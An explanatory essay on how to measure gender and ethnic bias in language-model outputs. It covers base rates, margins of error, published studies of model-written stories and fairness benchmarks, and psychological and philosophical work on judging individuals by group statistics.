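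A group of 20 people is too small to provide a base rate by itself, because a 50% share would have a margin of error of about ±22 points. The study therefore averages over hundreds of thousands of comparisons and subtracts the error expected from small groups. After this correction, GPT-4o-mini predicted the answers of Republican atheists slightly better than those of typical groups, although it had seemed unusually bad at predicting them before. Any two survey waves share about 60% of their respondents on average, so combining waves helps less than it might seem to.

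### Comparisons that need no population figure

A researcher can also compare a model's outputs with each other, which requires no population figure. Suppose a model writes 500 stories about "a Black woman who is an engineer" and 500 about "a white woman who is an engineer", and the engineer leads the team in 30% of the first set and 45% of the second. The difference is 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about ±6, so changing the engineer's ethnicity changed how often she led the team.

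Researchers can also compare how varied a model's texts are from group to group. *The Effect of Group Status on the Variability of Group Representations* (2024) had ChatGPT write texts about people of different races and genders, and measured how similar the texts within each group were. They were more alike for African, Asian and Hispanic Americans than for White Americans, and more alike for women than for men.

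To test whether race and gender together have an effect beyond their separate effects, a researcher needs data on all four groups. Suppose the engineer is the chief executive's first choice for promotion in 20% of stories about White men, 10% about White women, 10% about Black men and 5% about Black women. By subtraction, being a woman lowers the rate by ten percentage points and so does being Black, so the expected rate for Black women is 0%, and the actual 5% is higher. By ratios, each attribute halves the rate, so the expected rate is 5% and there is no extra effect. Either calculation is acceptable, but the researcher should choose one before seeing the results.

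These tests also need many outputs. With 100 stories per group and shares near 50%, the extra effect measured by subtraction has a margin of error of about ±20 percentage points.

Another test changes the order in which a model chooses attributes. Suppose 12% of its personas are Black women when gender comes first on the form, and 4% when ethnicity does. Whatever the true share is, at least one of these results must be wrong by four points or more. Wu and Xiao applied the same reasoning to whole tables of answers. When they reversed the order of two questions about race, 11.9% of the simulated population changed, so at least one version had to be wrong by about 6% or more. The actual errors were 24% and 31%. A consistent model can still be inaccurate. Another method in the same experiment gave identical results in either order but was wrong by 23%.

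None of these tests shows how often a group ought to appear. A model could treat Black and White women identically when the prompt names them, but never write about a Black woman otherwise. A difference between two outputs also doesn't show which one is wrong, or whether either is.

### The study of 500,000 stories

Shieh, Vassel and colleagues made comparisons both with and without population figures in *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases*. In 2023 they collected 500,000 short stories from five language models, using 100 prompts about school, work and relationships. Half of the prompts were about one successful person or two equals. The other half added someone who depended on the main character, such as a struggling student helped by a star student. No prompt specified race, gender or sexual orientation.

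For the unequal pairs, they calculated a subordination ratio:

$$R_{\text{sub}}=\frac{\text{group's share of dependent characters}}{\text{group's share of dominant characters}}$$

A ratio above 1 means the group appears more often in the dependent role. In the work stories, the median ratio across the models was 3.75 for Asian women and 0.69 for White men. In the school stories, Maria was the struggling student 13,580 times and the star student 364 times, while John was the struggling student 3,005 times and the star student 5,239 times.

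The calculation uses no population figure, but a ratio above 1 doesn't prove that a model exaggerates. For example, one prompt is about a doctor and a patient. In the labour figures that Shieh and colleagues list, 7.2% of doctors are Hispanic, compared with 19.1% of US residents. If patients are Hispanic at the same rate as residents, a model that matched both percentages would have a ratio of about 2.7 for Hispanic characters. Maria's school figures are much too lopsided for that kind of explanation to be plausible.

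Some published ratios are very large, such as 1,309 for Latino boys in Claude 2.0's school stories. Ratios this large depend on how few dominant characters there are. Across all of Claude 2.0's stories, Juan is in the dependent role 1,380 times and in the dominant role once. One more dominant Juan would halve his ratio, but he would still almost always be the one who needs help.

Shieh and colleagues needed a baseline to find out which groups were missing. They used US residents, even for the stories about work, because they wanted to measure omission beyond the inequalities that already shape jobs. White characters appeared about 79% of the time in the work stories, which is 1.34 times their share of residents. Labour figures for the same jobs average 74.8% White and 12.7% Hispanic. Those categories overlap by an unknown amount, so the share of non-Hispanic White workers is between 62.1%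 and 74.8%. Measured against the workforce, White characters would still be overrepresented, but the ratio would fall to between 1.06 and 1.27.

Shieh and colleagues had no census figure for people of Middle Eastern or North African origin in the categories they used, so they used the group's share of a set of Wikipedia biographies as the baseline, which works out to 3.8%. The biographies cover people from many countries, so the comparison can't show whether the stories underrepresent this group relative to the US population.

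For couples, Shieh and colleagues started from the share of people in a government survey who said they were gay or lesbian. They adjusted this share to 3.5% and split it equally between female and male couples, though they acknowledge that another official survey found more female couples than male ones. Using individuals to stand in for couples reverses the proxy described above and has the same weakness.

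The non-binary baseline is the most doubtful. In the same survey, 1.7% of people chose "none of these" instead of male, female or transgender, and Shieh and colleagues counted them all as non-binary. Measured against that figure, the stories severely underrepresent non-binary people, with about a tenth of the survey share, or 0.17%. But that is nearly three times the share in the 2021 census of England and Wales, where only 0.06% of people wrote that they were non-binary. The countries and questions differ, and either figure could be badly wrong.

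### When to report no verdict

A researcher has good reason to report no verdict when two official-looking figures support opposite conclusions, as with the non-binary characters, or when the output share lies inside the bounds and there is no defensible way to narrow them. The same applies if reasonable changes to an assumption reverse the sign of the gap, or if a proxy's likely error is as large as the gap.

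Researchers often resist reporting a wide range. Manski recounts that the statistician William Cochran helped propose worst-case limits for surveys with missing answers in 1954, but by 1977 considered them too wide to be useful. Manski thinks a wide range accurately describes what the data can establish, and that choosing a single number from it only hides the uncertainty.

A model may be biased even when the available data can't show it, so researchers should report the range and explain what data would settle the question. For the 6% share of Black women in the first example, a researcher could write that the real share is between 0% and 10%, and that 6% would be correct only if the odds of being a woman were about eight times higher among Black workers than among others. The researcher could add that a table of gender by ethnicity for this occupation would settle the question.

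## Judging a single assumption by a writer or a model

A novelist writes "The surgeon washed his hands", and a reader objects that surgeons can be women. Base rates can't settle that objection, because either pronoun would produce a gap. A single sentence has an output share of either 0% or 100% women, and 25.9% of US surgeons were women in 2025, so the gap would be −25.9 points with "his" and +74.1 points with "her".

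One "he" is also weak evidence of the writer's habits. Suppose half of all writers make every surgeon a man, and the other half make 74% of their surgeons men, matching the workforce. After one male surgeon, the chance that a writer belongs to the first half rises only from 50% to 57%. After ten stories, each with a male surgeon, it is 95%.

### Guessing one person's gender

Sometimes a writer refers to a real person without knowing their gender. A translator working from Turkish, for example, may have only the pronoun "o", which can mean "he" or "she". Suppose 78% of the people in a job are men. The table shows the expected results of three ways of guessing the gender of 10,000 people in that job.

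| Rule | Correct guesses | Women called "he" | Men called "she" | Women in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "he" | 7,800 | 2,200 | 0 | 0% |
| "He" at random, 78% of the time | 6,568 | 1,716 | 1,716 | 22% |
| Coin toss | 5,000 | 1,100 | 3,900 | 50% |

Always guessing the majority is right most often, at 78%. Guessing in proportion to the workforce is right only about 66% of the time, because a guess has to match the person by luck:

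$$0.78^2+0.22^2\approx 0.66$$

A translator who always writes "he" removes every woman from the collected text, as a model does when it always gives the most likely output, and everyone the translator gets wrong is a woman. Guessing "he" and "she" in proportion to the men and women in the job puts the right number of women in the text, but it correctly identifies only 484 of the 2,200 actual women. No way of guessing gives both the most accurate answer for each person and an accurate picture of the job, so a translator who wants both has to find out each person's gender.

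The accuracy argument doesn't apply to the novelist, since an invented surgeon has no true gender.

### The dispute over base rates and individuals

Psychologists and philosophers disagree about whether people should use base rates to judge individuals. In *The base rate principle and the fairness principle in social judgment*, Cao and Banaji (2016) illustrate the problem with two people, Jonathan and Elizabeth, one of whom is a doctor and the other a nurse. The base rate principle favours Jonathan as the doctor because more doctors are men, whereas the fairness principle gives each of them an equal chance of being the doctor.

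The base rates are stronger here than the figure for doctors suggests, because the puzzle also involves a nurse. In the 2025 US figures, 41.7% of physicians (outside surgery and two other specialties) and 87.3% of registered nurses were women. If someone picked a doctor and a nurse at random and got one man and one woman, the odds that the man was the doctor would be

$$\frac{58.3}{41.7}\times\frac{87.3}{12.7}\approx 9.6$$

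or about 91%. Someone who gives Elizabeth an even chance is ignoring a lot of information.

Most people say they would do that. Cao and Banaji asked 574 volunteers to rate who was the doctor on a scale from −3 (definitely Jonathan) to +3 (definitely Elizabeth), and the average was −0.30. The same people also took a timed sorting test of how strongly they associated each name with each job. They linked Jonathan with "doctor" much more clearly on this test, scoring −0.43, where zero is neutral.

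Some of the volunteers then learned that Elizabeth was the doctor. Their ratings moved to +2.64, but their scores on the timed test still leaned towards Jonathan, at −0.20. Volunteers who had learned only where the two went on holiday scored −0.30, so the fact about Elizabeth made little difference to the timed scores. The pattern held for a scientist and an artist, and for a doctor and a nurse with invented names. When both people were men, scores on the timed test matched the facts.

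Cao and Banaji call the timed results "implicit beliefs". That term seems too strong, and "associations" would be safer, because the participants had just correctly stated that Elizabeth was the doctor. Their least controversial point is that both principles stop applying once the facts are known. If a letter names the surgeon as Elizabeth, neither women's share of the workforce nor an assumption of even odds is relevant to choosing her pronoun.

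### Condemning a judgement and making it

Attitudes to such guesses are inconsistent. Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji (2018), in *People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others*, told 199 people that a man and a woman had each performed surgery. Asked who was more likely to be a doctor, 93% said both were equally likely. They then read that "person X" thought the man was more likely to be a doctor, and gave this opinion an average rating of 2.3 out of 7 for being fair, just, accurate and intelligent.

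Statistically, person X has a point, because nurses also perform some minor surgery. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds that someone is the doctor by the ratio of how often doctors perform surgery to how often nurses do. Suppose a man starts with a 69% chance of being the doctor and a woman with 31%, and doctors perform surgery ten times as often as nurses. Learning that the person performed surgery raises these chances to 96% and 82%. The difference shrinks from 38 percentage points to 14, and it would be zero if only doctors performed surgery.

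When Cao and colleagues asked another group for percentages, people reasoned much as person X had. They gave a man who had performed surgery an 86% chance of being the doctor, and a woman 78%. These answers were fairly close to the 88% and 72% that Bayes' rule gives from people's own starting estimates. But those starting estimates understated the base rate, giving the man about a 69% chance when the 2025 figures imply 91%.

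In a further study, the same people did both tasks, estimating percentages for pilots and rating person X in a case about doctors. Even those who gave person X the lowest possible ratings put the chance that someone who had spoken to air traffic control was the pilot at 92% for a man and 81% for a woman.

People who criticize others for an assumption they make themselves may not be hypocrites. Cao and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people may also infer that someone who volunteers such an opinion is more likely to be sexist than to be reasoning from statistics. That would explain why a reader objects to a novelist's "he" while privately picturing a man.

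The ratings also depended on the job. When person X said the same about a butcher, a firefighter or a construction worker, the ratings were close to neutral, and at least a third of people agreed. Butchers have a gender split similar to doctors', so the base rate can't explain why the ratings for these two jobs differed. Cao and colleagues suggest that the reason may be doctors' higher status, or stronger norms of equality in such professions. The number of complaints about an assumption is therefore a poor measure of how inaccurate it is.

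### The cost of ignoring base rates

The philosophical dispute concerns what people lose by refusing to use what they know. Gendler (2011), in *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias*, borrows an example from a CIA training text. A pilot who identifies planes correctly 80% of the time reports a Cambodian fighter in an area where 85% of the fighters are Vietnamese. Given that base rate, the pilot has only a 41% chance of being right, so the plane is more likely to be Vietnamese, and anyone who ignores the base rate will misjudge the odds.

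Gendler argues that people who live in an unequal society and reject its stereotypes either fail to learn its base rates, and so make errors like the one about the plane, or learn them and need mental effort to control the resulting associations. Her essay is mainly about race, but she says the problem arises for any common way of categorising people that a person rejects, which would include gender.

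Gendler's main example is the historian John Hope Franklin, who hosted a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington in 1995. A woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Franklin was one of the club's very few black members, and nearly all its attendants were black, so Gendler says that whatever the woman got wrong, she does not seem to have neglected the base rate.

But the example also shows how someone relying on a base rate can overlook better evidence. Franklin pointed out that all the attendants were in uniform, and he wasn't. If so, there was almost no chance that he was an attendant, whatever the proportions in the building. The woman could have avoided the insult by looking at his clothes, without ignoring what she knew about the club.

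Puddifoot (2017), in *Dissolving the epistemic/ethical dilemma over implicit bias*, gives a broader reply. She accepts that people lose something when their automatic responses don't reflect real inequalities, but argues that stereotyping often leads to further errors, so treating people as equally likely to have a trait is often more accurate as well as fairer. A person therefore can't defend an automatic stereotype just by showing that it reflects reality. The link between Jonathan and "doctor" may be such an error, since it persisted when it no longer fitted the facts.

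In one of Puddifoot's examples, two people choose candidates for a junior research job. Timothy sees the applicants' genders and associates the men more strongly with scientific leadership, because most senior scientists in his society are men. Farah reads the applications with gender removed. Timothy's association is accurate about today's senior scientists, but barriers to promotion hold back many women in that society, so it is a poor guide to which applicant has more ability. Farah can know the same statistics without using them in her decision.

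Forgetting the statistics would also have a drawback, because someone ignorant of stereotypes couldn't recognise when a stereotype had wronged another person, as the philosopher Alex Madva points out in *Stereotyping, Rationality, & the Cognitive Architecture of Virtue*. For example, an editor has to know that readers expect surgeons to be men in order to notice an unnecessary "he".

Accuracy and fairness don't always conflict, either. In *Statistically inaccurate and morally unfair judgments via base rate intrusion* (2017), Cao and colleagues describe tasks in which the accurate judgment is also the fair one. Gendler's dilemma is most convincing for quick reactions, such as the one at the Cosmos Club. It is weaker for writing, because a writer can know the workforce share, notice the first pronoun that comes to mind, and change it before anyone reads it.

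### When human writers mention gender

To judge human writers' assumptions from their texts, a researcher has to account for all the cases in which they don't mention gender. *Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?* examines when writers do mention it. People usually call a yellow banana just "the banana", but they almost always call a blue one "the blue banana". If writers treat gender the same way, they will write "female carpenter" and "male nurse", but just "carpenter" for a man and "nurse" for a woman.

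Counts would be misleading if writers stated gender selectively. Suppose writers discuss 97 male carpenters and three female ones, and state only the women's gender. All the carpenters with a stated gender would be women, although the writers nearly always had men in mind.

The study searched 119 billion words from Reddit and three billion from Wikipedia for 37 job nouns with adjectives such as "female" and "male". It found almost no relationship between how lopsided a job's gender split is and how often writers mention gender (a correlation of 0.13 on Reddit and −0.12 on Wikipedia). This is a weak test of the banana idea, though, because mentions can be rarer in a more lopsided job even when writers mark only the unusual gender. If writers marked every woman and no man, they would mention gender for 3% of people in a job with 3% women and 30% in a job with 30% women.

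On Reddit, writers used both "female" and "male" more often for jobs with more women, with correlations of about 0.5. This is stronger evidence against the idea that writers mention gender when it is unexpected, which predicts "male nurse" but not "female nurse". The paper suggests that people think of female-majority jobs as more gendered overall. On Wikipedia the relationship was weak. Picture captions seem to differ again, since Seshadri and colleagues found that caption writers do mention gender more when it is unexpected.

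The topic of conversation also affects the counts. The researchers noticed that most of the Reddit samples about female-majority jobs contained derogatory or sexually explicit material. A high count of "female nurse" may therefore reflect what people on a forum like to discuss rather than which gender they assume when they write "nurse". Asking writers to continue a story about a nurse would test that assumption more directly.

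### When an assistant influences the writer

When a person writes with a model's help, a single assumption may come from either one. *Contaminated Collaboration* asked 123 students to write a career plan for a person described in a short biography. The biographies came in pairs that differed only in name and pronouns. Students worked alone, with a neutral assistant, or with one that the researchers had secretly instructed to suggest stereotypical jobs. The researchers counted how often the recommended job matched the stereotype for the person's gender.

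| Writer | Biased instructions | Neutral instructions | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 74.0% | 35.1% | – |
| Students | 71.4% | 39.0% | 45.0% |

The biased assistant influenced the students' recommendations and how they described women. In essays about women, 48% of sentences were about independence or achievement when students used the biased assistant, compared with 64% when they used the neutral one. Essays about men changed little. None of the 42 students who used the biased assistant reported noticing anything unusual in its suggestions.

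Working alone, the neutral assistant recommended male-majority jobs to 67.5% of the men and the same share of the women, so its low matching rate doesn't mean that it suggested a balanced range of jobs. Given its overall matching rate of 35.1%, it must have recommended female-majority jobs to only about 3% of the women. Students who used the neutral assistant also had a lower matching rate than those without AI, but the difference was well within what chance would produce.

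The study can't show which essays the assistant changed. Of the 42 essays written with the biased assistant, 30 matched the stereotype. At the rate for students working alone, about 19 would have matched anyway, so the assistant may account for about 11 of the 30. A teacher reading one of the 30 couldn't tell whether it was among those 11.

These recommendations are also harder to defend than a guess about an unknown surgeon. The student already had information about each person's skills and experience, which were the same for the man and the woman. The higher share of women among nurses was no reason to recommend nursing to the woman and engineering to the man.

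### Describing a pattern and acting on it

Whether a model should use a base rate depends on whether the user wants a fact or a decision. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) distinguish descriptive tests, about what the world is like ("Which group is overrepresented in this job?"), from normative ones, about what someone ought to do ("Should there be a greater effort to recruit one of these groups?"). They call a third type correlation tests. These include prompts, such as the one for the novelist's surgeon, that ask for a character or a sentence without specifying whether the result should reflect the world as it is or as it should be.

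Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks and found that 32 rewarded models for treating all groups alike. They then wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions, half of which had answers that depended on a real or morally relevant difference between groups. Two models that scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on earlier fairness tests rarely reached 0.75 on the new ones.

Instructions to avoid bias usually made the models worse at recognising differences. A model could correctly answer that women were overrepresented in a job, then answer that neither gender was when told to be fair. This resembles the first of Gendler's two costs, because the instruction removed a true answer without preventing any unfair decision. The ten models date from 2024, so newer ones may respond differently.

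*Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) asks six newer models both kinds of question about the same cases. Each of its 697 scenarios has two equally qualified people from different social groups, such as two applicants for one interview. One prompt asks who is likely to be chosen, and the other asks who should be. The main score is the share of scenarios in which the model treats the two people equally when deciding, minus the share when predicting.

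Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average score, +0.55. It treated the two people equally in 79% of decisions and, given its score, in about 24% of predictions. GPT-5.5 had the lowest average score, −0.14, because in some areas it treated people equally more often when predicting than when deciding. A high score doesn't show that the predictions were correct, and an equal prediction may sometimes be sensible caution.

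The wording of the prompts accounts for part of the difference. In 255 scenarios, mostly about hiring and housing, the decision prompt included an instruction to select one person, which discouraged equal treatment. Without that instruction, GPT-5.5's score rose to +0.02. In forced choices, all six models also tended to favour whichever person came first. In simplified prompts, removing a single word such as "should" or "likely" changed a model's average by up to 0.46.

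Most of the pairs differ in several ways at once, such as race, gender and class, so the benchmark has no separate result for gender. It does show that a model's predictions are poor evidence of its decisions. A model that predicts an employer will pick the man may still recommend equal treatment, so an auditor has to test both predictions and decisions.

### Questions to ask of a single assumption

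One way to judge an assumption about gender is to ask whether the text needed one. A novel's main character usually needs a gender, but a summary of a patient's complaint can refer to "the surgeon" throughout. If the source gives the surgeon's gender, the writer should use it and doesn't have to guess. Unneeded assumptions can mislead the person who makes them, as in an old riddle that Cao and Banaji retell. A father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon who sees his injured son says, "I can't operate on this boy—he's my son!" The surgeon is the boy's mother, but one of the two psychologists, on first hearing the riddle in 1985, suggested that the dead man was an adoptive father.

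It matters whether the writer or model presents the gender as a guess. Google Translate used to turn the Turkish "o bir doktor" into "He is a doctor", so a reader who knew no Turkish would have assumed the original specified the gender. Wang and colleagues recommend offering both "he" and "she", as Google later did. Labelling a guess doesn't answer every objection. Person X said only that the man was "more likely" to be a doctor, and people still condemned the statement.

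Whether it is reasonable to assume someone's gender depends partly on how much harm a wrong guess would do. If a translator who guesses "he" is right 78% of the time, guessing is better than leaving gender open only if a wrong guess does less than about 3.5 times as much harm as a right one does good. For US carpenters, who are 96.9% men, the limit is about 31 times. A wrong pronoun may do almost no harm in a private note, but in a reference letter it could embarrass the applicant or confuse an employer, and the translator can usually avoid that risk by asking the letter's author.
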